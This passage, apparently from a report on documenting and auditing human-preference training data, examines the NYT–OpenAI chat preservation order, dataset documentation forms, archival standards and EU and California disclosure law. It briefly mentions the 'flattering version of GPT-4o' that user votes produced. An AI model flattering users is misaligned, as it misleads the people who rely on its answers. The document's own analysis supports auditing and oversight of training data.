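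The hold covered ChatGPT Free, Plus, Pro and Team, and most business customers that use OpenAI's API. It did not affect ChatGPT Enterprise, ChatGPT Edu or customers whose contracts prevent OpenAI from storing any of their data, according to *How we’re responding to The New York Times’ data demands* by OpenAI's chief operating officer, Lightcap (2025). OpenAI normally removes deleted chats from its systems within 30 days.

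In a brief of 23 May, OpenAI (2025) objected that people use ChatGPT to draft wedding vows and household budgets and expect to be able to delete them. It said that keeping everything would take months of engineering and complicate its compliance with privacy laws. It also noted that the publishers themselves thought at most 0.006% of the data might be relevant. OpenAI put the number of stored records at over 60 billion, so even 0.006% would be more than 3.6 million records.

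OpenAI offered an alternative that an archivist might have liked: two random, anonymised samples, one from the chats it ordinarily kept and one that also included chats it would have deleted. Both sides could then check whether deletion was removing a particular kind of evidence. The publishers declined. On 26 June the district judge, Sidney Stein, rejected OpenAI's challenge to the order. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Fails To Pare Back Order To Preserve User Data* (2025) reported that he thought it reasonable to infer that some users delete chats because they are infringing copyright.

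The two sides negotiated an end to the hold. *Stipulation and Order to Terminate OpenAI’s Ongoing Obligations Under the Preservation Order* (US District Court for the Southern District of New York, 2025) released OpenAI from the continuing duty to preserve chats as of 26 September 2025. OpenAI had to keep the chats it had already set aside, except those from the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the United Kingdom. It also had to go on preserving chats from accounts linked to websites that the publishers had named.

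In January 2026 Stein upheld orders for OpenAI to give the publishers 20 million chats with identifying details removed, according to National Law Review's *When Chats Become Evidence* (2026). OpenAI (2025) had argued that removing names and numbers would still leave private details in the conversations.

In a motion for sanctions, the News Plaintiffs (2026) alleged that OpenAI kept deleting chats despite the hold and, as a result, replaced over a million of the 20 million selected chats. They said it replaced another 731,402 because of a processing error, and that the substitutions left too few chats in which ChatGPT had searched the web. They also counted over 19 billion redactions, an average of about 950 per chat, and quoted the judge as calling the sample "unusable". OpenAI replied that the publishers were trying to "rewrite history" (MLex, *OpenAI says news outlets’ sanctions motion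 seeks to ‘rewrite history’*, 2026). The copyright case was still awaiting a summary judgment ruling in early November 2026 (Rijo, *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times*, 2026).

### What the hold left out

Lightcap said the chats still in storage date from April to September 2025. They may include conversations with the flattering version of GPT-4o, because chats that users deleted in late April could still have been within the 30-day period when the hold began. A researcher with access to them could study how that version talked to people.

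The same researcher would learn very little about why it talked that way. In its brief, OpenAI defined the data in dispute as users' prompts and the model's outputs, only one row of the table of records above. A chat does not show how OpenAI filtered its users' votes, how much weight it gave them or who approved the decision. The votes that helped train the update also came before it, so they would not be in conversations with the finished model.

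Ratings on the preserved chats may be stored separately from the chats themselves. Portable AI Memory's *OpenAI / ChatGPT*, a guide to moving data between chatbots, lists thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in a separate file from the conversations in users' data exports. This is weak evidence about OpenAI's internal storage, but it shows how a hold on chats could miss their ratings.

The order is not at fault for this, since publishers trying to prove copying need the words ChatGPT produced and have no reason to ask how OpenAI weighted users' votes. But the hold roughly reversed the tiered retention rule suggested for Skywork's pairs. It kept a huge volume of personal text but did not cover the small records of decisions that an auditor would want first. Access was also unsuitable for an audit, because only a small legal and security team could see the chats, and only to meet legal obligations.

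The hold is better documented than OpenAI's use of votes. The court papers show who ordered it, what it covered, when it started and stopped, and why European chats are missing, so anyone who later studies the surviving chats will at least know about that gap.

In a commentary on the orders, three lawyers at Duane Morris advise companies to list all the data their AI systems produce, including usage data and retention settings, and to build ways of pausing deletion for particular users, regions or products (Maatman, Donoho and Ryan, *New York Federal Court’s OpenAI Discovery Orders Provide Key Insights For Companies*). Such a list would make it easier to include votes in a future legal hold. An auditor would still need the reasons for using the votes, which someone has to record when the decision is made.

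### What OpenAI tells its users

According to OpenAI's help pages from 2026, individual users can opt out of having their chats used for training. They can still rate answers, but if they click thumbs-up or thumbs-down, OpenAI may train on the entire conversation (*How your data is used to improve model performance*). A person who opted out for privacy could therefore make a long conversation available for training by rating one answer in it.

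For business customers, by contrast, feedback sharing is off by default. According to OpenAI's *Sharing feedback, evaluation and fine-tuning data, and API inputs and outputs*, an organisation's owner has to switch it on in the Playground, a page for trying out models. Members then see a thumbs-down button, but the document doesn't mention a thumbs-up. Playground votes would therefore all be negative, and an analyst who merged them with ChatGPT's votes without recording the source could mistake the difference in buttons for a difference in opinion.

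If the same rules applied in April 2025, the votes behind the GPT-4o update came mainly from individuals, including some who had opted out of training. The 2026 pages do not show whether those rules applied then. OpenAI does not explain on either page how it filters or weights votes, or how long it keeps them. It also does not say there whether the 30-day rule for chats that users delete applies to copies already in a training dataset.

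## Dataset documentation forms compared with archival standards

OpenAI described the votes behind its April 2025 update in a few sentences spread over two blog posts. Researchers have been designing fuller ways to describe datasets since about 2018, and archivists had standards for describing records long before that. The dataset forms mostly describe a finished product, while the archival standards describe a body of records that accumulated over time and may still be growing. Preference labels are more like those records, though the newest dataset format can express most of what an archivist would want to record.

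### Forms written for people

The best-known form is the datasheet, which Timnit Gebru and colleagues proposed in *Datasheets for Datasets*, a paper that began to circulate in 2018. The name comes from the sheets that manufacturers supply with electronic components. A dataset's makers answer several dozen questions about why they made it, what it contains, how they collected and cleaned it, what it is good for, and how they will distribute and maintain it. They state who collected the data, how much those people earned and over what period they worked. They also say whether they kept the raw data, whether they plan to correct or delete anything, how they will announce changes, and whether older versions will stay available.

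Also in 2018, Emily Bender and Batya Friedman designed data statements for language datasets. They wanted dataset makers to describe the people who produced and annotated the text, including the annotators' age, gender, first language and training. If a dataset reuses earlier ones, its data statement includes theirs in an appendix. Anyone who followed this practice when merging preference datasets would therefore pass on whatever the earlier makers had written about their annotators.

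*CrowdWorkSheets* is probably the best suited of these forms to preference labels because it documents the labelling itself. Dataset creators record the exact instructions, how they checked that the wording was clear, the platform, the pay, and how they turned individual answers into the published labels. They also say whether they expect the labels to go out of date.

Mahima Pushkarna, Andrew Zaldivar and Oddur Kjartansson of Google proposed Data Cards in 2022 as summaries with several levels of detail. The template has a block for the current version, the date of the last update, the next planned update and the expected changes.

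Lambert, who wrote the textbook on RLHF, also helped to develop Reward Reports in 2022. Unlike dataset documentation, these describe a system that learns from feedback. The system's developers record what they want it to optimise, how they turned that aim into a reward, and which failures they know about. They also keep a change log and state in advance what would require them to revise the report. A Reward Report for GPT-4o would have had an obvious place to record the new signal based on users' votes.

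These forms allow for changes to datasets, but apart from Reward Reports, they mostly cover updates made after release, such as corrected labels or added data. By then, the instructions, workers and models behind a preference dataset have mostly finished changing. Reward Reports document a system while it changes, but they focus on the reward and don't cover individual labels.

### Croissant

Croissant is a format for a small file that accompanies a dataset and describes it in a form that programs can read. The 2024 paper *Croissant* notes that datasheets, data statements and data cards mainly serve human readers. The consortium MLCommons maintains the format and published version 1.1 on 29 January 2026.

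MLCommons' *Croissant Format Specification* (2026) lets a dataset's maker attach provenance to the whole dataset, a file, a column or a single value. In one example, a table of images lists the annotator's identifier, gender and age beside each label. If the table held pairs of answers instead of images, the auditor could use it to answer the first question on their list. But provenance is optional. The required entries are mostly basics such as the name, creator, licence and publication date, and even a version number is only recommended.

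MLCommons' responsible-AI extension, the *Croissant RAI Specification* (2024), adds fields for the annotation platform, the annotators' demographics, the number of labels per item, disagreements between annotators, and a maintenance plan. It allows only one description of the annotation protocol per dataset, so a lab that rewrote its instructions would have to put every version in the same block of text. MLCommons acknowledges that traceability was not a focus of this first version. In the extension, traceability means tracing a model's predictions to features of the data, which would not help anyone trace a label to the person who gave it.

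That version, 1.0, was still in use in November 2026. MIT's *RAI Metadata*, a guide to a tool that writes Croissant files, shows how details can be lost when documentation is put into a standard format. A user can list each activity with its dates and the people responsible, but version 1.0 attaches the type of collection to the whole dataset. If one activity was a survey and another was web scraping, the tool reports both types without showing which activity was which. Earlier releases of the tool also recorded that a dataset contained synthetic data when a user typed "false" in quotation marks to say that it didn't.

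The Croissant specification treats a dataset that keeps growing as "live" and advises against changing its version number merely because new data has arrived. A lab that added a batch every week for five weeks could end up with five different bodies of data under one number. MLCommons does allow a new number for a major change in meaning, which new instructions would surely be, but somebody at the lab would have to recognise this. The lab could keep the batches distinct by storing each in its own file with a checksum. The specification does this in a stock-price example, with one file per day, because a finished day's data does not change.

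Croissant has spread quickly. MLCommons (2026) counts 700,000 datasets with Croissant metadata and says that the new version makes chain-of-custody checks possible. The count is weak evidence that provenance is documented, because the large hosting sites generate most of a Croissant file automatically. NeurIPS, one of the main machine-learning conferences, warns authors that these sites fill in only the core fields.

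In May, Vanschoren, Palla and colleagues (2026) announced in *Responsible AI metadata requirements for the Evaluations and Datasets Track NeurIPS 2026* that every dataset submission must include responsible-AI metadata. Authors have to name their source datasets and describe how they collected, filtered and labelled the data, including the instructions they gave annotators and any agreement scores they have. NeurIPS may reject a submission that leaves these fields out.

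This is a substantial step, and NeurIPS's *Croissant RAI Metadata Editor* includes good questions about who or what did each piece of work, including what happened when a language model labelled first and people reviewed the result. The form has room for five activities, with up to four agents each. HH-RLHF's weekly online batches alone would fill all five, so its makers would have to merge some activities or edit the file by hand. The rule applies only to people who submit to the conference, so it doesn't cover a lab that trains on private labels without submitting.

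### Describing records from the whole to the part

The International Council on Archives publishes the General International Standard Archival Description, or ISAD(G), whose second edition dates from 2000. It sets rules for describing archives, from the fonds down to the single item. One rule is that an archivist shouldn't repeat at a lower level information already given at a higher level.

ISAD(G) has 26 elements. Three of them would be especially useful for preference data: the history of custody, the appraisal and destruction of material, and "accruals", meaning material the archivist expects to receive later. But only six elements, including the title, creator, dates and extent, are essential for exchanging descriptions between institutions, so a description can be valid without recording what was discarded.

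ISAD(G) is easiest to apply when one body created the whole fonds. Peter Scott devised the series system for the Australian government's archives, where departments merged, split and changed their names so often that this was seldom true. His system keeps one register of series and another of agencies, with dated links between them. When bridge inspectors move to another ministry, the archivist closes the link to the old ministry, opens one to the new ministry and leaves the description of the files unchanged. Links also connect each series to those before and after it.

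Scott's method carries over well to preference labels. A lab could keep separate registers of its batches, annotator pools, instructions and models, and connect them by date. When a new model arrived, the lab would add one link instead of writing a new datasheet or revising an old one to cover both models.

Records in Contexts, which the International Council on Archives released in version 1.0 in 2023, generalises this approach into a network of records, agents, activities and rules. The council intends it to replace ISAD(G) and three companion standards. An agent can be a person, an organisation or a mechanism such as software, so a description can include the model that wrote an answer. It can also include the annotators' instructions, as a rule that governed an activity.

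PREMIS, a data dictionary for digital preservation that the Library of Congress maintains, includes records of events. An event record gives the type of event, its date, what happened, the outcome, and the files and agents involved. A note such as "On 12 May a script deleted 300 pairs because they contained phone numbers" would be a usable event record if it also named a person and gave a file identifier.

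The Open Archival Information System (OAIS) describes the institution that keeps the files. It came out of space agencies' work and became an international standard in 2003. A producer gives the archive a package of data, the archive turns it into another package for long-term storage, and readers receive copies made for their needs. This would suit a preference dataset with a full version available under supervision and a redacted version for the public. The archive must also keep whatever its readers need to understand the data. For example, readers can't interpret a preference strength of 3 without the wording of the scale. OAIS assumes that an archive has accepted responsibility for the data, which is not the case for most preference datasets.

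### PROV

The World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), which sets web standards, published PROV in 2013 as a common way to express provenance. Croissant 1.1 uses PROV. *Embedding Provenance in Computer Vision Datasets with JSON-LD* (Vonderhaar, Procko and Elvira, 2026) quotes the W3C's definition of provenance, which covers the "entities, activities, and people involved in producing a piece of data or thing".

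An entity is a thing, such as a file, a label or a set of instructions. An activity takes place over a period of time, using some entities and generating others. An agent, such as a person, an organisation or a program, is responsible for an activity or an entity. For example, a week of labelling is an activity that uses pairs of answers and generates labels, and the annotators are agents who act on behalf of the lab.

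PROV also has terms for the plan an agent followed, which fits annotation instructions well, and for the moment an entity ceases to exist, which fits a deletion. Both terms are optional. A record containing only "file B derives from file A" is valid PROV, but an auditor could trace lineage from it and still learn nothing about the people who made the choices.

### HH-RLHF as a single datasheet

Someone with Anthropic's paper and the released files could fill in a shortened datasheet for HH-RLHF like this:

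| Section | Entry |
|---|---|
| Motivation | Anthropic collected the data to train a helpful and harmless assistant |
| Composition | About 161,000 training pairs, each with the conversation so far, two replies and a label |
| Missing from each pair | Annotator, date, strength of preference, exact model |
| Collection | Workers from MTurk and Upwork chatted with models and chose between two replies |
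| Period | Unknown, except that the online round lasted about five weeks |
| Instructions | Published in the paper, with later advice sent over Slack |
| Processing | Anthropic left out the weakest preferences and reversed the red-teaming labels |
| Number removed | Unknown |
| Raw data kept | Unknown |
| Distribution | Public, in separate files |
| Planned updates | Unknown |

This is a respectable datasheet, and many published datasets have nothing as good. Readers can at least see the entries marked "unknown". The entries on collection and instructions are a worse problem, because they are true of the dataset as a whole but could mislead someone who applied them to a particular pair. The collection entry looks complete, but the workforce changed during the project. The instructions entry mentions later advice without showing which labels it affected.

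### HH-RLHF as three series

An archivist would describe the same data as one collection with three series. At the top go the facts that apply throughout, such as the use of two replies at each turn and the rule about weak preferences. The series then record what differed:

| Level | Comparisons collected | Source of the replies | Dates | Instructions in force | Removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
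| Series 1: base | 44,000 helpfulness, 42,000 red teaming | A model trained to imitate a good assistant | Unknown | Version unknown | Number unknown |
| Series 2: rejection sampling | 52,000 helpfulness, 2,000 red teaming | Best drafts, chosen by a reward model trained on labels from series 1 | Unknown | Version unknown | Number unknown; red-teaming pairs apparently missing from the release |
| Series 3: online | 22,000 helpfulness | A succession of models, and some replies edited by annotators | About five weeks, dates unknown | Version unknown | Number unknown |
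| Batches within series 3 | About 4,400 a week on average, true sizes unknown | Unknown for each week | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |

The base and rejection-sampling rounds must have had batches too, but too little is public to list them. The table below gives a PROV record for the third week of the online round. The middle column shows what outsiders know, and the right-hand column is invented to show what staff could have recorded at the time.

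| Part of the record | Known | Invented complete entry |
|---|---|---|
| Activity | Third week of labelling, dates unknown | Labelling, 7–13 March |
| Entities used | Pairs of replies, model versions unknown | Pairs from models 3a and 3b, with the version beside each reply |
| Entity generated | Labels, number unknown | 4,612 labels in one file, with a checksum |
| Agents | MTurk and Upwork workers, number and identities unknown | 27 workers under coded identifiers, with the platform for each |
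| Acting on behalf of | Anthropic | Anthropic |
| Plan | General instructions; unknown whether the Slack advice had gone out | Instructions version 4, plus the advice of 2 March |
| Derivation of the models | Earlier labels, exact set unknown | Series 1, series 2 and the first two online batches |
| Later filtering | Weakest preferences left out, number unknown | 389 comparisons moved to restricted storage under rule 2, approved by the data lead |

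The table compares the three descriptions against the auditor's nine questions. Its last column assumes that Anthropic had completed every batch record during collection.

| Question | Datasheet | Series, from public facts | Series, with complete records |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Who gave each label? | Platforms only | Platforms only | Yes, by coded identifier |
| 2. When, and in which batch? | No | Round only | Yes |
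| 3. Under which instructions? | General text | General text, with the gaps visible | Yes |
| 4. Which model wrote each answer? | No | Type of model for each round | Yes |
| 5. What does the label leave out? | Strength of preference, values missing | Same | Yes, with the values |
| 6. What did the makers remove? | One rule | One rule and one apparent gap | Number, reason, approver and location |
| 7. What does the data descend from? | Anthropic's collection | Also which rounds shaped later ones | Yes, up to the release |
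| 8. Is this the file that trained the model? | No | No | Yes, if the model's own record cites the checksum |
| 9. Where are the answers written? | In the datasheet | In the finding aid | In the finding aid and batch records |

The middle column is only slightly better than the datasheet, because rearranging the public facts cannot supply the ones that Anthropic never published. Archival description is therefore unlikely to rescue old datasets, but it does show an auditor exactly what to request. It would have helped more during collection, when an empty box for the instruction version in a weekly record would have prompted someone to fill it in while they still remembered.

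The documentation would have taken only 40 entries, eight for each of five online batches, whereas writing the same eight beside each of 22,000 labels would take 176,000. Vonderhaar and colleagues embed provenance in each image and acknowledge that this may be hard to scale to hundreds of thousands of images. ISAD(G)'s rule against repetition avoids most of this problem. Only the facts that vary within a batch, such as the annotator, the time and the model, need their own columns, and software can fill those in.

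### What the dataset forms miss

The worked example points to four weaknesses in the dataset forms, though they are not equally serious.

A single document has to cover many batches. Dataset makers could instead write a datasheet for each batch, much as NeurIPS requires a separate Croissant file for each dataset in a collection and accepts that some information will be repeated. The 14 batches behind Llama 2 would then need 14 long datasheets with mostly identical answers, and a reader would have to compare them line by line to find the differences.

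Changed instructions do more damage, because an auditor may judge early labels by a rule that didn't exist yet. Suppose that in week four of a six-week project, a lab tells annotators to prefer a refusal when a user asks for a dangerous drug dose. Annotators prefer the refusal in 30% of such pairs before the rule and 90% afterwards. If there are equal numbers of these pairs before and after the change, the rate in the merged dataset is 60%. An auditor who has only the final instructions would conclude that annotators ignored the rule 40% of the time, when they departed from it only 10% of the time after it was introduced. *CrowdWorkSheets* does ask for the precise instructions, and a careful dataset maker might include every old version, but the labels would still need dates to match them to the right version.

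The datasheet, the data statement and the data card also have no standard question about which model version generated each item, because their designers were thinking of photographs, web pages and recorded speech. This omission is serious for preference data, though Croissant can record the model version in an ordinary column.

The forms cover removals better. Datasheets have a question about data cleaning, including the removal of instances, so an honest dataset maker would mention the filter. They have no question about who decided to use it, why, or what happened to the removed material. ISAD(G) has an element for this information, but it is optional, so it doesn't guarantee that the information is recorded either.

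### Whether version control is enough

Engineers might reply that they already keep all these records. Version control stores every version of a file and records who changed it and when, and pipeline logs show which program ran on which data. The history of UltraFeedback's corrected copies partly supports this view, because outsiders could reconstruct most of it from public GitHub messages.

In a hypothetical repository, an engineer deletes 3,100 of 40,000 preference pairs on 12 May with the commit message "clean data". An auditor with access can list and read the deleted pairs, which most published datasets don't allow. But the auditor can't tell whether the engineer removed the work of a team that had misread the instructions or of people who kept disagreeing with the lab. If the message had been "team B used the March instructions, removal approved by the data lead", the repository would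 contain a proper appraisal decision.

Vonderhaar, Couder and colleagues (2026) also found gaps in popular tracking tools such as MLflow and Data Version Control. According to their paper, *Verifying Machine Learning Interpretability Requirements through Provenance*, these tools handle dataset versions, model versions and training settings, but were not designed for details like preprocessing steps or the choice of features. This criticism may be a little harsh, since a team can store its filtering script in the repository next to the data.

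Vonderhaar and colleagues used a software library that writes PROV records. In one test, they saved the provenance of a simple linear regression, followed the recorded steps in Excel and got the same formula. The example is tiny and involves no human labels, but it suggests that adding provenance to an ordinary pipeline takes only a few lines of code.

A pipeline log begins when the data arrives, so it would not have recorded Anthropic's Slack advice to annotators or a vendor's decision to replace half its workers. Labs may also delete logs after a few months, and they rarely let outsiders read them. A lab that put its instructions, batch files, filter scripts and the reasons for its decisions in one repository, and preserved it, would have most of what an archivist wants. The repository would still need a guide, because few outside auditors could work through thousands of changes without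 one.

### How well dataset makers document their work

Two linked studies from the University of Toronto evaluated dataset documentation against standards from data curation, a field that draws on archives and libraries. Neither focused on preference data. They looked at datasets from a NeurIPS track that asks authors for documentation, so the results may make documentation in the field look better than it is.

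Bhardwaj, Gujral and colleagues presented the first study, *Machine Learning Data Practices through a Data Curation Lens*, at FAccT 2024, a conference on fairness and accountability in computing. They wrote a rubric with 19 elements, including authenticity, reliability, annotation and reusability, and applied it to 25 datasets. For each element, they graded a dataset "pass" or "fail" on a minimum standard, then "none", "partial" or "full" on a standard of excellence. Six of the datasets had no datasheet or similar document. For some of the other 19, the documentation departed from the standard form in ways that left out essential details, or gave information that nobody could check.

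In the second study, Bhardwaj, Gujral and colleagues (2024), in *The State of Data Curation at NeurIPS*, brought the total to 60 datasets. The main results come from the last 30, spread evenly over three years:

| | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median share of minimum standards passed | 78% | 67% | 61% |
| Median share of "full" scores for excellence | 29% | 25% | 13% |

The best dataset passed 86% of the minimum standards and the worst 39%. The share of datasets with datasheets or similar forms fell from 80% in 2021 to 50% in 2023, although NeurIPS had tightened its requirements in the meantime. With about ten datasets a year, that is a drop from roughly eight to five, which could easily be chance. Bhardwaj and colleagues sensibly claim only that they found no improvement.

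The totals also combine quite different criteria. No dataset passed on environmental footprint or on "context awareness", which required the makers to describe their own social position and perspective. An auditor of labels could do without the first and perhaps the second. Passes made up 93% of the ratings on collection, processing and annotation, which matter more here.

The gap between the minimum standard and the standard of excellence is more worrying for an audit. Every dataset met the minimum for reliability because its makers had described what the data represented. Many fell short of excellence because other people had no way to verify that description. In one case, the makers described the videos their screen captures came from, but no one else could get the videos. HH-RLHF would probably meet the minimum and fall short of excellence for the same reason.

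Better reviewing might help, and Bhardwaj and colleagues propose a specialist reviewer for documentation. Each assessment took them about an hour in the later rounds. The track received 987 submissions in 2023, so checking each one once would take about half a year of full-time work. This seems manageable for a conference of that size, especially since some submissions contain no new dataset.

### Archival terms in unfamiliar hands

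The FAccT study is also the best evidence that archival concepts are hard to apply. Three raters scored each dataset, and their agreement ranged from 0.45 to 0.89 on a scale where 1 is complete agreement and 0 is agreement no better than chance. The share of ratings in dispute fell from 32% in a training round to 25%, 23% and finally 7%.

Bhardwaj and colleagues say they cannot tell whether a better rubric or more practised raters produced the improvement. In the last round, the raters also read one another's comments and could change their scores, which probably explains part of the fall to 7%. Raters in the second study could revise their scores too, so its median agreement of 0.90 does not show how consistently raters working independently would apply the rubric.

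The raters were the paper's own authors, who had varying experience of machine learning and curation. Their early disagreement is more striking because people who had helped to write the rubric could not apply it consistently. With only authors as raters, the study did not directly test whether ordinary machine-learning researchers could apply the rubric consistently, although its abstract says that they struggle.

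The word "reliability" caused some of the disagreement among raters. The rubric used it in Duranti's sense, so raters had to judge whether later users could still rely on the data to represent the facts it described. One rater gave a dataset full marks because it had a permanent identifier and a maintenance plan. A second gave the same dataset partial marks for the maintenance section of its datasheet, and a third gave it none. Engineers call a system reliable if it keeps working, and by that standard the full marks were reasonable. Bhardwaj and colleagues call such words "false friends", a term for words that look alike in two languages but mean different things.

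They describe three other difficulties. Open-ended criteria, such as those on ethics, let raters apply different expectations. Some questions required technical knowledge that some raters lacked. For example, a table in a common file format counts as readable only if somebody has also defined its columns. Raters also could not always tell how much of a dataset's past its makers were responsible for. When judging integrity, some were unsure whether it meant the original data, the processing or the final file. The second study's rubric has 18 elements and no longer includes integrity.

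For the last difficulty, Bhardwaj and colleagues draw on the chain of custody to suggest that dataset makers document all they can about their own work and point to other people's documentation for the rest. Under this rule, Argilla would have had to explain its new way of choosing the preferred answer but could have pointed to documentation from UltraFeedback's makers for GPT-4's original ratings.

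In *Datasheets for Digital Cultural Heritage Datasets*, Alkemade, Claeyssens and colleagues (2023) adapted the datasheet for digitised collections. They needed more room to describe repeated selection, since a collector, a library and a digitisation project may each have chosen from what the previous one kept. They also wanted version information, because collections such as digitised newspapers keep growing. They report, however, that practitioners can find datasheet templates to be "straitjackets", and that the archivists' own encoding standard draws the same complaint.

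Their answer was to let institutions skip questions. That makes sense for a library with very mixed holdings, but it is risky for datasets. Dataset makers who altered the standard forms left out essential details, and a lab with something to hide would skip the question about removals first.

A short set of compulsory facts, followed by free text, might avoid both problems. A Croissant user study with ten datasets offers some support. According to slides hosted by NeurIPS, annotators agreed more often on the core fields than on the responsible-AI ones, though they had trouble telling "creator" from "publisher", which are both core fields. For preference data, a form could ask staff to attach the instructions annotators saw that week and to state how many pairs they removed and who approved the removals. These questions address reliability in Duranti's sense, and staff could answer them without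 knowing the concept.

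## Legal duties and outside assessors

The law requires some documentation even of preference data that never leaves the company, although nobody has to fill in a datasheet or a Croissant file for it. Since August 2025, the European Union's AI Act has required companies to document how they train general-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude. A California law on training data took effect in January 2026. Both laws cover preference data, but neither requires much detail about it, and most of what the EU requires stays confidential.

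### What the EU requires of general-purpose models

The AI Act's *Annex XI* lists the basic documentation requirements. A provider, meaning the company that puts a model on the market, must describe the type and provenance of its training data and how it obtained, selected, cleaned and filtered the data. The annex does not mention annotators, labels or human feedback. It mentions "alignment and fine-tuning" only in a clause about testing and adapting the most capable models, which the Act classes as posing systemic risk.

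A less obvious clause, which may be more useful to an auditor, requires providers to explain what they designed the model to optimise for and why they made their main design choices. These duties did not yet apply when OpenAI added a reward signal based on users' votes in April 2025. A provider that did the same today would arguably have to document the change and give a reason for it.

The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), which companies can voluntarily sign to help show that they comply with the Act, is more specific. Its documentation form has a field for how the provider obtained and selected its data, including the "methods and resources used to annotate data". The form's sample description of a training process mentions a model "post-trained on a dataset of human preferences for 10 epochs".

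The form leaves little room for either. It recommends 300 words on how all the data was obtained, selected and annotated, and its fields on training and data add up to about 2,000 words. These have to cover web text as well as preference labels. A provider could cover the labels in one sentence saying that contractors compared pairs of answers under written guidelines. In *Can the EU Code of Practice improve AI transparency*, the Open Data Institute welcomed the mention of annotation but wanted the names of the organisations that did the work and details of the human labour. If the form named the vendor, a regulator would at least know whom to ask next.

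Signatories also promise to update the form when a model changes, protect it from unintended alteration, and keep old versions until ten years after the model's release. Few dataset makers do as much. But the promise covers only the description of the data, so a lab could delete every preference label the day after training without breaking it. In 2025 Meta declined to sign the code and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, so neither has made this promise, though both still have to obey the Act.

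The public gets a separate summary of the training data. The Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* allows a provider to list its main data collections and describe the other sources in a narrative. The summary is largely meant for copyright holders, who want to know whether a company used their books or photographs.

The code's form takes its data categories from this template, and those categories split up preference data. Labels bought from a vendor would probably count as a private third-party dataset, votes from ChatGPT users as user data, and GPT-4's ratings as synthetic data. A reader who saw all three boxes ticked could not tell that any of the data consisted of preferences.

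### High-risk systems

EU law has more specific rules on labels for high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants or assesses people's credit. The AI Act lists annotation and labelling among the steps that the provider of such a system must manage, and requires the system's technical documentation to cover labelling procedures and the provenance of the data. The provider must keep that documentation for ten years after the system goes on the market. It must also keep the system's automatic logs for at least six months, but these record what the system does in use, so an auditor could not learn from them how it was trained.

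The Act originally set 2 August 2026 as the start date for most of these duties. The "digital omnibus", a package of amendments that the Commission proposed in November 2025, moves the date to 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products.

A chatbot does not become high-risk because people's preferences shaped it. But a firm that builds a hiring tool on a general-purpose model has to document how it labelled its own data. The code's form marks its annotation field as information for regulators, not for firms that build on the model. The firm may request more information if it needs it to comply with the Act, and a model provider that has signed the code should normally answer within 14 days, subject to trade secrets. Without that information, the firm could have careful records of a few thousand labels of its own and almost nothing on the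 preference labels that taught the underlying model which applicants' answers sound good.

### California's AB 2013

California's Assembly Bill 2013 applies to anyone who offers a generative AI system to Californians. The developer must post a "high-level summary" of its training datasets that addresses twelve topics, according to a court ruling quoted in Chambers' *Trade Secrets 2026* (2026). The statute counts fine-tuning as training, so it covers preference data. It also indirectly covers annotation by requiring developers to describe the types of any labels in their datasets.

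The table sets the auditor's nine questions against the two regimes.

| Question | EU code's form, for regulators on request | AB 2013, for the public |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Who gave each label? | Methods and resources used for annotation, in general terms | Sources or owners of the datasets |
| 2. When, and in which batch? | No | Period of collection and date of first use |
| 3. Under which instructions? | Only if the provider chooses to summarise them | No |
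| 4. Which model wrote each answer? | Models used to generate synthetic data | Only whether the developer used synthetic data |
| 5. What does the label leave out? | No | No, but the types of labels |
| 6. What did the makers remove? | General methods of cleaning and filtering | Whether they cleaned or changed the data, and why |
| 7. What does the data descend from? | Broad categories of source, and rights to third-party data | Sources, and whether the developer bought or licensed them |
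| 8. Is this the file that trained the model? | No, though the form has a field for a hash of the model | No |
| 9. Where are the answers written? | In a form that the provider keeps | On the developer's website |

AB 2013 covers dates better, and developers' answers are public. But a developer can answer for its datasets as a group, so it might give a single collection period for web pages gathered over five years and preference labels gathered over six weeks.

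Companies' existing statements suggest how general such answers can be. OpenAI's standard account of how it develops its models lists three sources of information: the public internet, partners, and whatever users, human trainers and researchers provide or generate. The last category combines the people whom the first question is meant to distinguish. Anthropic's 2025 documentation for Claude Opus 4 is a little more specific, saying that workers on data platforms help to improve the company's models through preference selection, safety evaluation and adversarial testing. An auditor would learn from this that paid workers provided some of the labels, but not how many, when or under which instructions.

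The Foundation Model Transparency Index, a scorecard by researchers at Stanford and elsewhere, found the same reticence across the industry. In its 2025 edition, companies averaged 40 points out of 100, down from 58 in 2024, and were especially opaque about training data. The researchers changed the indicators and added companies between editions, so the fall does not show that each company became more secretive. IBM scored 95, and xAI and Midjourney scored 14 each. In the first edition, in 2023, companies earned fewer than one in five of the available points for indicators on data labour, which included workers' wages, where they lived and what instructions they received.

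### xAI's challenge

Three days before AB 2013 took effect, xAI sued to stop it. According to Bloomberg Government's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025), the company called the law a "trade-secrets-destroying disclosure regime" and argued that training datasets are "valuable precisely because they are not public". xAI also claimed that the law violates its right to free speech by forcing it to speak.

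On 4 March 2026 Judge Jesus Bernal refused to block the law while the case continues, finding that xAI had not shown it was likely to win (PPC Land, *Court denies xAI's bid to block California AI training data law*, 2026). He did not find that the law is constitutional, as Jones Walker's *When Courts Become the Regulator* points out. xAI appealed, and its brief called the decision "flawed from top to bottom" (Moreno, *X.AI Urges 9th Circ. To Block Calif. AI Data Disclosure Law*, 2026). In the summer CAIDP, an advocacy group that supports the law, expected the appeals court to rule before the end of 2026, according to its guide to the case, *Training Data Transparency (AB 2013)*.

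Much may depend on how strictly the appeals court examines the law under the First Amendment. Lawfare notes that the court's choice of standard could also affect other AI transparency laws. A state law requiring disclosure of annotators' instructions would be much more intrusive and would have to meet the same standard.

CAIDP objects that xAI took a mass of personal data and copyrighted work from other people and is claiming it as its own secret. This objection is fair for scraped text but weaker for preference data, because a lab writes the instructions itself and pays for the labels. xAI's argument is therefore probably strongest for the records an auditor most wants.

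### Data-protection law

An auditor would like a lab to keep old labels, with identifiers, for years, but the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts this. A company may keep data in a form that identifies people only for as long as the purpose of processing it requires. People can also have their data erased in many circumstances, for example if they withdraw consent and the company has no other legal ground for keeping it.

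A preference label is personal data if the lab can trace it to someone, even through a coded identifier. In 2017 the EU's Court of Justice treated an examiner's comments on a trainee accountant's exam script as information about the examiner as well as the candidate. An annotator who marks one answer as better than another is in much the same position.

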